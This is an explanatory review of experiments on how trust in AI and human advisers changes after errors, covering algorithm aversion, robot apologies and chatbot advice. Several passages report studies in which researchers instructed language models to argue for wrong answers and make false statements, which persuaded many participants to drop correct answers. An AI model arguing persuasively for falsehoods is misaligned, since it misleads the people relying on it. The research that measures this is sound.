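Errors on easy tasks seem especially damaging. Moradinezhad and Solovey summarise an experiment by Madhavan and colleagues in which an aid helped people detect targets and was right 70% of the time. All the aid's errors came on easy trials for one group and on difficult trials for another. People who saw errors on easy trials trusted the aid less, misjudged its reliability and disagreed with it more often.

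One reason may be that people notice errors more often on easy trials and mistake some errors on difficult trials for successes. They may also assume that an aid that fails at something easy will do even worse at something hard. This is a sensible inference about a person, but different things may be difficult for a machine.

But people sometimes accept wrong suggestions even on easy questions. In Moradinezhad and Solovey's quiz, participants whose first agent was usually wrong got an average of 1.6 of the first ten questions wrong, compared with 0.7 for those whose first agent was usually right. Nearly everyone in an earlier test had answered these questions correctly without help. Some participants said they had known the answer but followed the agent anyway. So experimenters can't assume that an error will reduce trust in an adviser just because the right answer seems obvious.

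An adviser can also make people's later decisions worse by understating its confidence in suggestions that are right. Dhuliawala and colleagues showed another group five right answers with a stated confidence of only 10% to 40%. This lowered bets less than five confidently wrong answers did, but it reduced later winnings almost as much. Participants then gained 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 after confident errors and 5.2 with no such interruption.

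In the robot experiment, participants lowered their bets more when the robot failed physically than when it moved the wrong object. The evidence that the five failures had different effects is weak, because the difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests (p = 0.068). If the difference is real, one explanation is that a robot that puts the wrong object, such as a stapler, in the bin has still shown that it can pick something up and drop it in the right place.

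Some participants also disagreed with the researchers about what counted as a failure. When the robot threw away the reusable flask, 42% said it had completed the task, although the plastic bottle was still on the table. This helps explain why that error did not lower bets. A few people took the marker-pen error as disobedience, much as players in the puzzle games sometimes took bad play as a sign of bad intentions.

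### Whether distrust spreads

A bad suggestion could also affect how people respond to other kinds of suggestions, especially if one AI system handles many tasks. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested this by mixing trivia and mathematics questions and making the AI confidently wrong about only one type. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected type and 0.53 cents on the other, so more than half of the effect carried over.

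Biswas and colleagues gave each participant three more distinct tasks: checking grammar (where the AI was right 30% of the time), planning a trip (60%) and answering questions about pictures (90%). Each task had ten questions, and participants learned the right answer after each one. A participant whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points lower at the end of one task started the next with an estimate about 3 points lower.

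This spillover had only a small effect on behaviour. The researchers' estimates imply that a 10-point fall in expected accuracy lowers the chance of using the AI by about 4 percentage points when a participant is about equally likely to use it or answer alone. If a bad experience lowered expected accuracy by 50 points in one task, 15 points of that fall would carry over, reducing the chance of using the AI at the start of the next task by only about 6 percentage points.

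Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks are unrelated. That seems too strict. The same AI performed all three tasks, and a user who doesn't know how its abilities relate to one another can reasonably take failure at one task as weak evidence about the next. At most, the participants gave this evidence too much weight.

Distrust of one adviser may not spread to a different one. Moradinezhad and Solovey had participants answer two sets of 50 questions, each with a different on-screen agent. The agent nodded and smiled broadly when the participant moved the cursor over the answer it favoured. A good agent favoured the right answer 80% of the time and a poor agent 20%. Whether the first agent was good or poor did not significantly affect how often participants chose the answer the second agent favoured.

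Participants did rate a good second agent higher when the first had been poor, which is the opposite of distrust spreading. On a scale from 10 to 70, the second agent averaged about 56 (calculated from the published averages) among people whose first agent was poor, and about 36 among those whose first agent was good. Participants filled in the questionnaire after working with both agents, so a good agent probably looked better next to a poor one. With about nine people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on behaviour.

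Biswas and colleagues cite a less reassuring experiment by Richardson and colleagues, in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. People may be more likely to generalise from one adviser to another when they see them as examples of the same technology than when each has its own face, but neither experiment tested this.

*Adjust for Trust* tracked trust from one decision to the next. People answered 30 questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer and confidence. After each question, they learned the right answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10. The more trust they reported after one question, the more likely they were to switch to the AI's answer if they disagreed with it on the next. The correlation was between 0.80 and 0.95 in the three versions of the experiment.

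These correlations exaggerate how well a rating predicts an individual decision, because the researchers first averaged the decisions made at each level of trust. They also combine changes within each person with differences between people. Someone who likes AI may give high ratings and follow its advice throughout, so the result doesn't prove that an error on one question reduces reliance on the next.

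The differences were still large. In one version, 20 doctors diagnosed patients from written descriptions. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 40% at other times. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower.

### Apologies, explanations and further successes

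Some designers try to restore trust by having the machine apologise. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, with 30 students and a four-legged robot that delivered foam bricks in one task and counted them in another. In each task, the robot first succeeded and showed a happy face. Later it failed, showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 100 throughout, and the average was 65.3 before they worked with the robot.

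| Average trust | Delivering bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After the success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After the failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a short pause | 65.2 | 61.0 |

Trust fell by 19.5 points when the delivery failed and rose by 8.6 after the apology, a recovery of 44%. In the counting task, trust regained 7.7 of the 20.1 points it had lost, or 38%. Every participant received an apology, so the experiment can't show how much of the recovery the apology caused. Ratings might have risen anyway as people's initial annoyance faded, or because participants guessed why the researchers were repeating the same questions straight after an apology.

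The apology seems to have improved people's opinions of the robot's manner more than of its ability. In the delivery task, ratings of its friendliness and communication rose to the high 70s after the apology, above their level before the experiment, while ratings of its competence recovered only to the low 60s. Buchholz and colleagues found a similar pattern with Sam, whose apology was associated with higher ratings of trustworthiness but not significantly higher ratings of competence. This is sensible, because an apology gives people little reason to expect the next attempt to succeed.

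Further successes do give them such a reason. The robot in the betting experiment never apologised, but people's bets rose above their starting level after it succeeded twice. The two robot experiments used different measures and failures, so they don't show that success works better than an apology. A direct comparison would randomly assign people to see an apology, a success, both or neither after the same failure, then ask everyone to bet on the robot's next attempt.

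Explaining an error can also restore reliance. Moradinezhad and Solovey summarise an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people looked for a camouflaged soldier with help from an automated aid. After seeing the aid make mistakes, most participants chose to rely on themselves, even when it made half as many mistakes as they did. Trust and reliance increased when the researchers explained why the aid might make errors, although the explanation did not guarantee that the aid was reliable. Such an explanation could therefore lead people to rely again on a bad adviser as well as a good one.

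*Adjust for Trust* tested explanations of the suggestion itself. Whenever a participant's trust fell to 4 out of 10 or lower, the AI gave a short argument for its next answer, whether or not that answer was right. At these moments, participants rejected right answers 13–31% less often than people who received no explanations, and their final decisions were 10–19% more accurate. They were not just following the AI more often, because the combined rate of wrongly rejecting and wrongly accepting advice also fell. Showing explanations on every question helped less, and made the doctors' decisions worse.

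Participants had to wait 15 seconds with the explanation on screen, and some of the benefit may have come from the extra time to think. In a separate test, a message shown for ten seconds, saying the AI was thinking, did not help people with low trust. But that delay came before they saw the AI's answer, so they couldn't use the time to consider the suggestion.

Trust ratings don't reliably predict behaviour after an error. In the Paderborn experiment, people kept using the advice although their trust remained low. In the two-agent quiz, people gave good agents very different ratings but followed them about equally often. However, ratings did predict the next decision in *Adjust for Trust*, and in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people's estimates of the AI's accuracy predicted whether they used it.

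The timing and wording of the question may explain some of this difference. In the studies where ratings predicted behaviour, participants gave them immediately before the next decision and were asked how useful or accurate the AI would be on the current task. Participants in the Paderborn experiment rated their trust only about every 48 images, and those in the quiz rated each agent after they had finished working with both. The 44% and 38% recoveries after the robot's apologies also come from ratings. Those ratings covered the robot's friendliness as well as its ability, so the recoveries could overstate how much people would rely on it again.

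## Experiments that compare a machine's error with a person's

Many researchers believe that people forgive a person's mistake sooner than a machine's. If so, a bad suggestion from an AI partner would damage trust more than the same suggestion from a colleague. Experiments that study only a machine's errors can't test this, because they don't show how people would have reacted to the same errors from a person.

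The best-known evidence is in *Algorithm Aversion* by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015). They used the term for people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a better algorithm, and argued that seeing the algorithm make mistakes is an important cause.

### Betting on a model or on a person

In the first of five studies, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They predicted how well real past students had done, as a percentile of the class, from information such as test scores, work experience and interview quality. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

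The researchers randomly assigned participants to see 15 of their own forecasts, 15 of the model's, both or neither. Participants who saw forecasts learned the right answer after each one. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for the next ten students. They earned $1 for each of the chosen forecasts that was within 5 percentiles of the right answer.

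Another of the studies, with 1,036 people online, had participants predict where US states ranked by number of airline passengers, a task in which the model had a much larger advantage. They saw ten forecasts instead of 15 and bet on only one more forecast. The shares in the table come from two reanalyses of the researchers' data, *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings*.

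| Forecasts that participants saw first | Chose the model (students) | Chose the model (airline passengers) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 54% |
| Only their own | 63% | 60% |
| Only the model's | 26% | 44% |
| Both | 23% | 42% |

Seeing the model's forecasts cut the share of participants who chose it by about 40 percentage points in the student task and 14 in the airline task. Seeing their own errors did not significantly change participants' choices. Most participants would have done better with the model. Its average error was 23 percentiles in the student task, compared with 27 for participants, and 4.4 ranks in the airline task, compared with 8.3.

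Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen its forecasts. The difference was significant in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison.

In another study, participants chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part earlier. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were again less likely to choose it, so pride in their own judgement can't fully explain the effect.

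These studies don't show what a single error does. In the student task, the model came within 5 percentiles of the right answer only 18% of the time, so a typical participant saw it miss that target about 12 times out of 15 and was reacting to a long and rather poor track record.

Their reaction was also partly reasonable. Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants in the student task to estimate how often each forecaster came within 5 percentiles.

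| Forecaster | Estimate by people who saw no forecasts | Estimate by people who saw only this forecaster | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 47% | 28% | 18% |
| Participant | 37% | 27% | 14% |

People who saw the model's forecasts judged its accuracy better than people who didn't, though they still overestimated it. Their mistake was in comparing the model with themselves. Those who saw only the model's results had learned how hard the task was for the model but not for them, and they estimated their own success rate at 33%, above the 28% they gave the model.

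This doesn't explain the choices of people who saw both. They estimated the model's success rate at 37% and their own at 32%, yet 77% bet on themselves. Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in both forecasters also chose the human. Many people seem to want a machine to be clearly better before they give up control to it. However, participants in the student task made these estimates after betting and making ten more forecasts, so some may have adjusted their estimates to fit their bets.

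Whether people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person also depends on how researchers measure confidence. On a five-point scale, seeing the model's forecasts lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this, while seeing the human's forecasts lowered confidence in the human in only one. But when Dietvorst and colleagues asked how many of the 50 states each forecaster would rank exactly right, both estimates fell by about half. Among people who had seen only the model's forecasts, estimates for the model fell from 30 to 15, though it actually ranked 6 exactly right. Among people who had seen only their own forecasts, estimates for themselves fell from 17 to 8, though participants actually ranked 2 exactly right.

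### Why a machine's error might cost more

One explanation is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect, so an error surprises them more. *Mortal Versus Machine* (Prahl, 2018), a dissertation on human and automated advice, describes this expectation as the "perfect automation schema". The airline estimates fit this explanation, since people expected far too much of the model before they saw it.

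When people expect more of a forecaster, an error can lower their estimate of its accuracy further, even if they learn from the machine and the person in the same way. In the Beta model, someone who expects 80% accuracy, with the weight of ten past cases, lowers the estimate by about 7 percentage points after one error. Someone who expects 50%, with the same weight, lowers it by about 5. A larger fall for the machine is therefore weak evidence of a double standard, unless people expected the same accuracy from both at the start.

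Expectations of perfection don't seem to fully explain why seeing the model's forecasts made people less likely to choose it. Among participants in the airline task who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63% of those who hadn't seen its forecasts chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. This 8-point gap was smaller than the 14-point gap among all participants, but still significant.

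People may also see a machine's errors as systematic. Prahl suggests that people take one mistake as a warning of similar ones, because they assume the machine follows a fixed program and can't adjust. This is sensible if a bug caused the mistake, since the same circumstances will produce it again. But a forecasting model also makes errors because the future is partly unpredictable. If a student does badly because of an illness that no forecaster could have foreseen, the wrong forecast doesn't mean the model has a fault.

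People also tend to think that machines can't learn. Participants in the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues compared the model with the human forecaster on a scale from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (the human is much better). Their ratings averaged 3.7 to 3.9 for learning from mistakes and were similar for improving with practice. They thought the model was better at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently. These ratings don't show that beliefs about learning caused anyone to reject the model.

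Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) tested that link more directly and found that people were more willing to choose an algorithm when they had reason to think it could learn from its mistakes. This is reasonable, because an algorithm that learns should make fewer errors in future. But a company could also win back users by advertising a product's ability to learn, even if the product repeats the errors that drove them away.

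*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) describes a proposal by Dietvorst and Bharti that people become less sensitive to additional error as errors grow. If missing by 30 feels little worse than missing by 20, a person may accept a forecaster with a larger average error in exchange for a better chance of a nearly perfect answer. This would help explain why people choose humans for very uncertain forecasts, but it's hard to apply to the airline task, where participants thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right.

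The choice that experimenters offer also matters. In the student task, participants had to let the algorithm make all ten forecasts or none. Later experiments in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. The judge-adviser procedure always gives participants this freedom, so it may produce less aversion than an all-or-nothing choice between the same forecasters.

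### What people prefer before they see an error

People are generally willing to rely on machines at first. In both tasks in the table of choices, more than half of the people who had seen no forecasts chose the model. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, likewise found that people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. When the researchers asked other academics to predict the result of one of their experiments, the academics expected the opposite.

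People's preference for the algorithm's estimate weakened when the alternative was their own estimate instead of another person's. Professionals who make forecasts regularly also relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

Algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion, in the original sense, are compatible. The same person might prefer a machine's advice at first and abandon it after seeing it fail. But Logg and colleagues cite an older study by Dijkstra in which people still preferred an algorithm's advice after seeing it make mistakes.

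Initial preferences also depend on the task. When Vodrahalli and colleagues varied only the label on the advice, the AI label had more influence on judgements about paintings, cities and incomes, while the human label had more influence on judgements about sarcasm. When asked afterwards, most participants in each task said that the more influential source was better at it. They had received no feedback on individual questions, so these differences probably reflect beliefs they already held.

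Recent work with AI chatbots also gives little support to the idea that people generally dislike machines. In a preregistered experiment, Antoniou asked people to judge whether five answers to economic questions were correct. Some participants believed the answers came from human economists, and others believed they came from AI chatbots. Participants did not systematically favour answers attributed to humans. Antoniou also cites an experiment by Germann and Merkle in which people choosing between human and algorithmic fund managers cared mainly about returns and showed no strong preference for either type.

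Antoniou's participants had no record of the chatbots' mistakes, so the experiment does not show whether people who use today's systems forgive a system's mistakes less readily than a person's.

### When both advisers give the same bad advice

Testing for a double standard requires a person and a machine that make the same errors. Dietvorst and colleagues write that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing them make "the same mistake", but the two forecasters in their studies made different mistakes, and the human's were usually larger. This makes people's tolerance of the human more striking, but the studies don't show how people would have reacted to identical errors.

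*Understanding algorithm aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017) compared human and automated advice in a forecasting experiment. Participants did not generally use the human's advice more than the machine's, but after bad advice they reduced their use of the machine's advice significantly more than their use of the human's. This is stronger evidence of a double standard than the betting studies provide, because participants had not clearly favoured either adviser overall.

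Prahl's dissertation describes a follow-up that closely controlled the quality of the advice. It analysed data from 308 people who used the judge-adviser procedure to make 20 forecasts for a hospital, such as what share of next month's gloves should be in small sizes. The study presented the adviser as either a program called OptiLytics or an experienced doctor called Logan, but a computer calculated every suggestion by making the participant's own first forecast better or worse by a fixed percentage. The adviser therefore didn't seem better to participants who forecast badly than to those who forecast well.

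After ten forecasts, participants received a new adviser of either the same type or the other. The new adviser gave good advice for the first six rounds, bad advice in one later round, and slightly bad advice in another. After each forecast, participants saw how far off they and the adviser had been, and how much their own error had supposedly cost the hospital.

Participants used a new automated adviser more at first if it had replaced the doctor than if it had replaced another program. After it gave bad advice, they used it less and thought its advice was of lower quality. Both groups received advice of the same quality from the same kind of program, so the difference came from their previous adviser. Prahl argues that meeting a human first makes people more aware of what they expect from a machine. If an office replaces a colleague with software, use might therefore start high and fall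 sharply after an early mistake. This might not happen if the office is upgrading old software.

This comparison is between two groups with automated advisers, so it doesn't by itself show that people are harsher on machines than on humans. But Prahl draws that conclusion from the dissertation's experiments as a whole, and cites several earlier experiments in which people also reduced their use of a machine more than that of a person after the same mistake. The result also fits de Visser and colleagues' finding that trust fell less when a failing adviser was more human-like.

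A recent experiment with a robot found the reverse. In *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration* (Guo, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, about 40 people built figures out of blocks with guidance from a teammate, either a human-like robot called Navel or a person secretly working with the experimenter. In the second round, the teammate made a deliberate mistake that led to the wrong figure, then apologised, explained the error and promised to do better.

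Participants trusted the robot less than the person at the start. After the mistake, their trust in the person fell more sharply than their trust in the robot. Trust in the robot later returned to its starting level, while trust in the person did not fully recover.

The person may have lost more trust simply because participants had trusted the person more to begin with. Ratings of the two teammates' competence fell and recovered similarly. The robot did not end up ahead on every measure. Participants' stated willingness to rely on it returned to its starting level, but the gap between the robot and the person on this measure widened again after the apology.

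Guo's recruitment method could also have affected the result. Friends and a sister helped to recruit people and sometimes played the human teammate, so some participants may have known their teammate. A mistake by someone they knew may be more surprising than one by a stranger. The thesis also measured trust only with questionnaires, so it doesn't show whether people would have followed the next instruction.

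Starting expectations help reconcile the Delft result with the betting studies. In the betting studies, people were more confident in the model before they saw any forecasts, and their confidence in the model fell more. In the Delft study, people began with more trust in the human, and their trust in the human fell more.

Starting expectations explain Prahl and Van Swol's result less easily, because participants hadn't generally preferred either adviser. They may still have expected more consistency from the machine, or taken its bad advice as a sign of a lasting fault. An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving both advisers the same long record of good suggestions and checking that people rate them equally. Each adviser would then make the same error before giving a test suggestion.

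### How the meaning of "algorithm aversion" changed

The original studies of algorithm aversion concerned people who avoided an algorithm after seeing it err. In 2016, Dietvorst and colleagues, who ran those studies, applied the term more broadly to people who don't use algorithms "after learning that they are imperfect", which a person can learn without seeing a mistake. Others, including Reich and colleagues in their summary of earlier research, use it for any general preference for human advice. Antoniou quotes a definition in which people show algorithm aversion if they discount identical advice more when it comes from a computer.

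*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024), a law article, treats people's tendency to forgive humans more readily than algorithms as only one of five mechanisms behind algorithm aversion. *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion* explains that some researchers use the term only when the algorithm is recognisably the best option, while others have no such requirement.

These definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same people. Suppose participants reject 40% of correct suggestions from an AI and 40% of correct suggestions from a person. They have rejected a lot of good advice from the AI, but they have treated the two advisers alike. Now suppose they reject 20% of the AI's correct suggestions before seeing it make an error and 40% afterwards, but reject 40% of the person's throughout. The error has reduced their reliance on the AI, but they still don't prefer the person.

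*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

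Kahn and colleagues count every rejection of correct AI advice as algorithm aversion, and report a rate of about 45% in both samples. Other researchers call such rejections under-reliance. A person might reject correct advice because they trust their own eyes, doubt this particular system, or dislike advice from anyone. Kahn and colleagues describe feedback only for the practice trials, which came before any advice, so participants had little chance to learn that the AI had made a mistake.

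The rate may also include people who never disagreed with the AI. Kahn and colleagues say they analysed only cases from the five easier trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But their analysis covers 1,592 trials by members of the public, which is close to the total number of easier trials with AI advice, whether or not the AI disagreed (702 people × 5 trials × 45% with AI advice, or about 1,580). They also define following the advice as switching to it. If they included agreements, someone who was right at first, received correct advice and kept the same answer would count as averse to algorithms. The advice was right about half the time and people seldom switched, so this alone could produce a rate not far below 50%.

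In both samples, participants changed their answers slightly more often after advice from the AI than after advice from the human analyst, but neither difference was significant. Cadets responded more to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, and 4.6% of the time when told that these were still under way.

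## Repeated conversations with language models that are right or wrong

In many of the experiments so far, an adviser gave an answer without reasons, and participants soon learned whether it was right. A chatbot usually gives reasons for its answer, and its users may never find out whether it was right. Jones and colleagues studied how people respond to such an adviser in four preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and analysis plans published in advance. A record of wrong answers made people less likely to accept a language model's next answer, but only if the researchers told them the right answers along the way.

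### Four conversations and a test

In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. One was whether a billiard ball would be smoother than an exact model of the Earth of the same size. Each question had two possible answers, and the students got 49% right, about the same as guessing. They also rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%.

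The students then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to defend and allowed it to make false statements. A typical conversation lasted just over a minute and contained six messages. After each conversation, the student answered the question again and learned the right answer.

The first four conversations gave the model a track record. It defended the right answer every time for some students, half the time for others, and never for the rest. The researchers chose two questions the student had confidently answered correctly and two the student had confidently got wrong. The model disagreed with the student on two of the four, so each student had only two chances to learn who was right when they disagreed.

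The fifth conversation was the test. The model always argued against the student's first answer, and it was right for about half of the students in each group. The researchers picked a question the student was unsure about (average confidence was 21%), which made the model's answer hard to judge directly. They estimated that students would have switched answers about 40% of the time by chance.

A second experiment repeated the procedure with 128 other students but without feedback. The table shows how often students in both experiments adopted the model's fifth answer.

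| Model's first four answers | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 95% | 90% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% |
| All wrong | 61% | 89% |

When students received feedback, they adopted the model's answer 34 percentage points less often after it had given four wrong answers than after four right ones (p = 0.005). The adoption rate for a model that had been right half the time fell in between and did not differ significantly from either. Without feedback, the model's record made almost no difference.

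The students followed the always-wrong model 61% of the time, and whether that was over-reliance depends on what they expected beforehand. In the Beta model, someone who starts with 8 imagined successes and 2 failures expects 80% accuracy at first and still expects 8/14, or 57%, after four errors. That is better than the students did alone, which was roughly as well as guessing. Someone who gives the same starting expectation the weight of only two cases (1.6 successes and 0.4 failures) would expect 1.6/6, or 27%, after the same errors. With two possible answers, advice that is right 27% of the time is evidence for the other answer, so this person should have ignored the model's arguments.

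### Giving up an answer that was confidently right

In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues tested whether people resist a bad adviser better when they already know the answer. They tested each of 420 students on the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence. That confidence averaged 95%. The model always defended the wrong answer. Some students had a conversation with it, while others saw only a one-line hint stating the supposedly correct answer. The researchers also randomly assigned who received feedback, so its effect could not be due to differences between groups tested at different times.

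The table shows how often students gave up their right answer for the model's wrong one.

| Form of advice | Feedback | Model right four times before | Model wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Hint | No | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, nearly half of the students who talked to a model that had already been wrong four times abandoned a right answer they were almost sure of. Only about 3% would have switched by chance. The questions often misled people, so participants had some reason to be open to persuasion. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

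The 10-point difference in favour of the always-wrong model was not significant. With about 50 students in each conversation group, a rough calculation suggests that a bad record without feedback could have lowered adoption by up to 10 points or raised it by up to 30. The experiment therefore rules out a large loss of trust but not a small one.

Feedback lowered adoption of the always-wrong model's answer from 48% to 21% and raised adoption of the always-right model's answer from 38% to 67%. Part of the increase may have occurred because students also learned from the feedback that two of their four confident answers were wrong.

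Conversations were much more persuasive than hints overall (42% compared with 17%). It is less clear whether a good record also helps more in conversation. With feedback, the record made a difference of 46 percentage points in conversations and 19 for hints. Jones and colleagues compared odds instead of percentages and found no significant difference between the two effects. Calculated from the percentages in the table, a good record multiplied the odds of adoption by about 8 in conversations and 5 for hints. The results are consistent with students learning whether the model's answers were reliable, without building any rapport with it.

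### Resisting a bad argument without distrusting its source

When a model disagreed with them in the first four conversations of the second experiment, students without feedback adopted the always-right model's answer 83% of the time and the always-wrong model's answer 53% of the time. This difference alone doesn't show that they had lost trust in the always-wrong model.

Students already favoured true answers in their first conversation, before the model had a track record. When the model argued for an answer different from theirs, they adopted it 88% of the time if it was true and 54% of the time if it was false. By the fifth conversation, in which each model was right for about half the students, the gap between the models had disappeared. Students had rejected some of a model's bad arguments without becoming less willing to believe that model.

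In the third experiment, students again adopted more true answers than false ones in conversations without feedback (81% compared with 48%), but this gap was not detectable in the first conversation and grew over the next three. Students may have been learning about the model, but if so, what they learned did not help them in the fifth conversation. With hints, they were no better at resisting false answers than true ones, which suggests that the arguments had helped them recognize the false answers.

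People also needed some knowledge of their own to recognise a bad argument. Combining the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that defending the truth made a model about 1 percentage point more persuasive when a participant was 50% confident, but 17 points more persuasive at 90% confidence. People often ask chatbots about things they don't know, which may be when they are least able to spot a mistake.

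Jones and colleagues suggest that students were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Receiving advice may also increase trust before anyone has checked it. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which some of the 300 participants, chosen at random, received AI advice on planning events. Those who received it became more confident in both the AI and themselves.

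The students' ratings showed some awareness of the errors. Without feedback, they rated how often the model said incorrect things at 3.0 out of 7 when it had been right all four times, and at 4.0 when it had been wrong half the time or every time. With feedback, the ratings were 3.0 when it had been right every time, 4.6 when it had been wrong half the time and 5.6 when it had been wrong every time. Students who had learned that the model was wrong all four times rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, but most of them still adopted its fifth answer.

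Students who received feedback on the always-wrong model were much less sure why it had been wrong. The researchers asked them separately whether the model had made mistakes and whether someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers, and the students rated these explanations 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. The model was following instructions and could have answered the questions correctly.

The reason for an error affects what a person should do next. If an adviser is ignorant, its answer to a question with two options may be no more accurate than a coin toss. If it is deliberately defending wrong answers, the person should choose the other option. But students had little evidence to tell these cases apart, and the consent form had warned everyone that the study involved some deception. Even those whose model had been right four times rated deliberate misdirection at 4.2.

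### Whether people start with high trust

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is "lost rather than gained", though they had expected students to be wary at first and to gain trust as the model proved reliable. Their fourth experiment tested this conclusion with US adults recruited online, who made 263 final decisions. Everyone received feedback, and the adviser was right in either all or half of the first four conversations. Participants were about as confident in their answers to the first four questions as in their answer to the fifth, which makes the conversations easier to compare.

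When the language model, now OpenAI's GPT-5, disagreed with a participant in the first conversation, it persuaded them 83% of the time. After the model had given four right answers, the rate was 90%, not a significant increase. However, the model was right in about 80% of these first conversations and only half of the fifth ones, so the 83% figure is too high for a fair comparison.

The researchers also calculated a better baseline for adoption, 74%, using only first conversations in which chance decided whether the model was right. Compared with this baseline, adoption was 16 percentage points higher after four right answers (p = 0.041) and 19 points lower, at 55%, after two right and two wrong. People therefore gained trust in this experiment, as they did after confirmed right answers in the third experiment, but two wrong answers reduced trust more than two right answers increased it.

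Trust can fall more after errors than it rises after correct answers even if people give both equal weight, because a high estimate of a model's accuracy has more room to fall than to rise. For example, an estimate of 80%, based on 8 successes and 2 failures, rises by about 6 percentage points after four more successes but falls by about 9 after two more successes and two more failures.

### Human advisers with the same record

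In the fourth experiment, participants also advised one another, with the same instructions to defend an assigned answer. People adopted a human adviser's fifth answer 51% of the time after a perfect record and 45% after a mixed one. They adopted the language model's fifth answer 90% and 55% of the time, respectively, so the record had a significantly larger effect when the adviser was the model (p = 0.002).

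This may not be algorithm aversion, because participants weren't told whether their adviser was human, and 53% of those who talked to a human thought they had talked to an AI. Human advisers also had less trust to lose, since they won only 50% of disagreements in the first conversation.

The human advisers may have gained little from being right because they explained their answers badly. Even when defending a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the language model. One wrote that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". A participant who later learned that this adviser was right might reasonably have thought the adviser was just lucky.

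### What the design leaves open

The conversations differed from ordinary chatbot use in ways that could make bad advice more or less persuasive. The models defended answers the researchers had chosen, whereas a chatbot that gives a wrong answer by mistake might express doubt or correct itself when challenged. GPT-4.5 sometimes conceded. Across all four experiments, language models conceded more often as a session went on, and by the fifth conversation they did so in 13% of cases where they defended a false answer. Nearly half of all concessions concerned one question about a sourdough starter. Students rarely adopted an answer that the model had abandoned, so a model that conceded less often would probably have misled slightly more of them.

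The choice of questions removed a clue that people may normally use to judge an adviser. Jones and colleagues cite experiments by Pescetelli and Yeung in which people learned about an adviser's quality without feedback, by coming to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them. That works if people are usually right when they are confident. In the first four conversations of the student experiments, participants were confidently wrong half the time, so they could not judge the model's accuracy by whether it agreed with them. Someone who asks a chatbot about a subject they know well may notice its errors sooner.

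Questions with only two options also make wrong answers look more plausible. In an older experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger, people estimated the dates of historical events and learned, without feedback, which advisers were better. A guess of 1450 for the US Constitution is obviously wrong even to someone who doesn't know the exact date.

The evidence that people fail to adjust without feedback comes only from students at one US university, and nobody earned money for being right. The online experiment had an older and broader sample, but it gave everyone feedback. Each participant had only one test conversation, so the experiments can't show how long a loss of trust lasts or whether further right answers would restore it.

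Language models may also have less influence over decisions that depend on a person's own priorities. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity, either alone or after discussing it with ChatGPT or another person. Neither kind of conversation changed how much people gave. Unlike a physics question, this decision had no correct answer that a better-informed adviser could supply.

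### Wrong answers that go uncorrected

Jones and colleagues required every participant to talk to the adviser. When people can choose whether to ask for help, they might protect themselves by asking less often. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of an animated turtle, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that an AI would probably invent, and the model was almost always wrong.

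Access to the AI made people far less likely to admit they didn't know an answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, while those who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In a repeat with prewritten AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the experiments, when nothing was at stake, people without AI gave the right answer 27.5% of the time and people with it 9.2%. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with AI were more confident (75.9 out of 100) than people without it (29.6).

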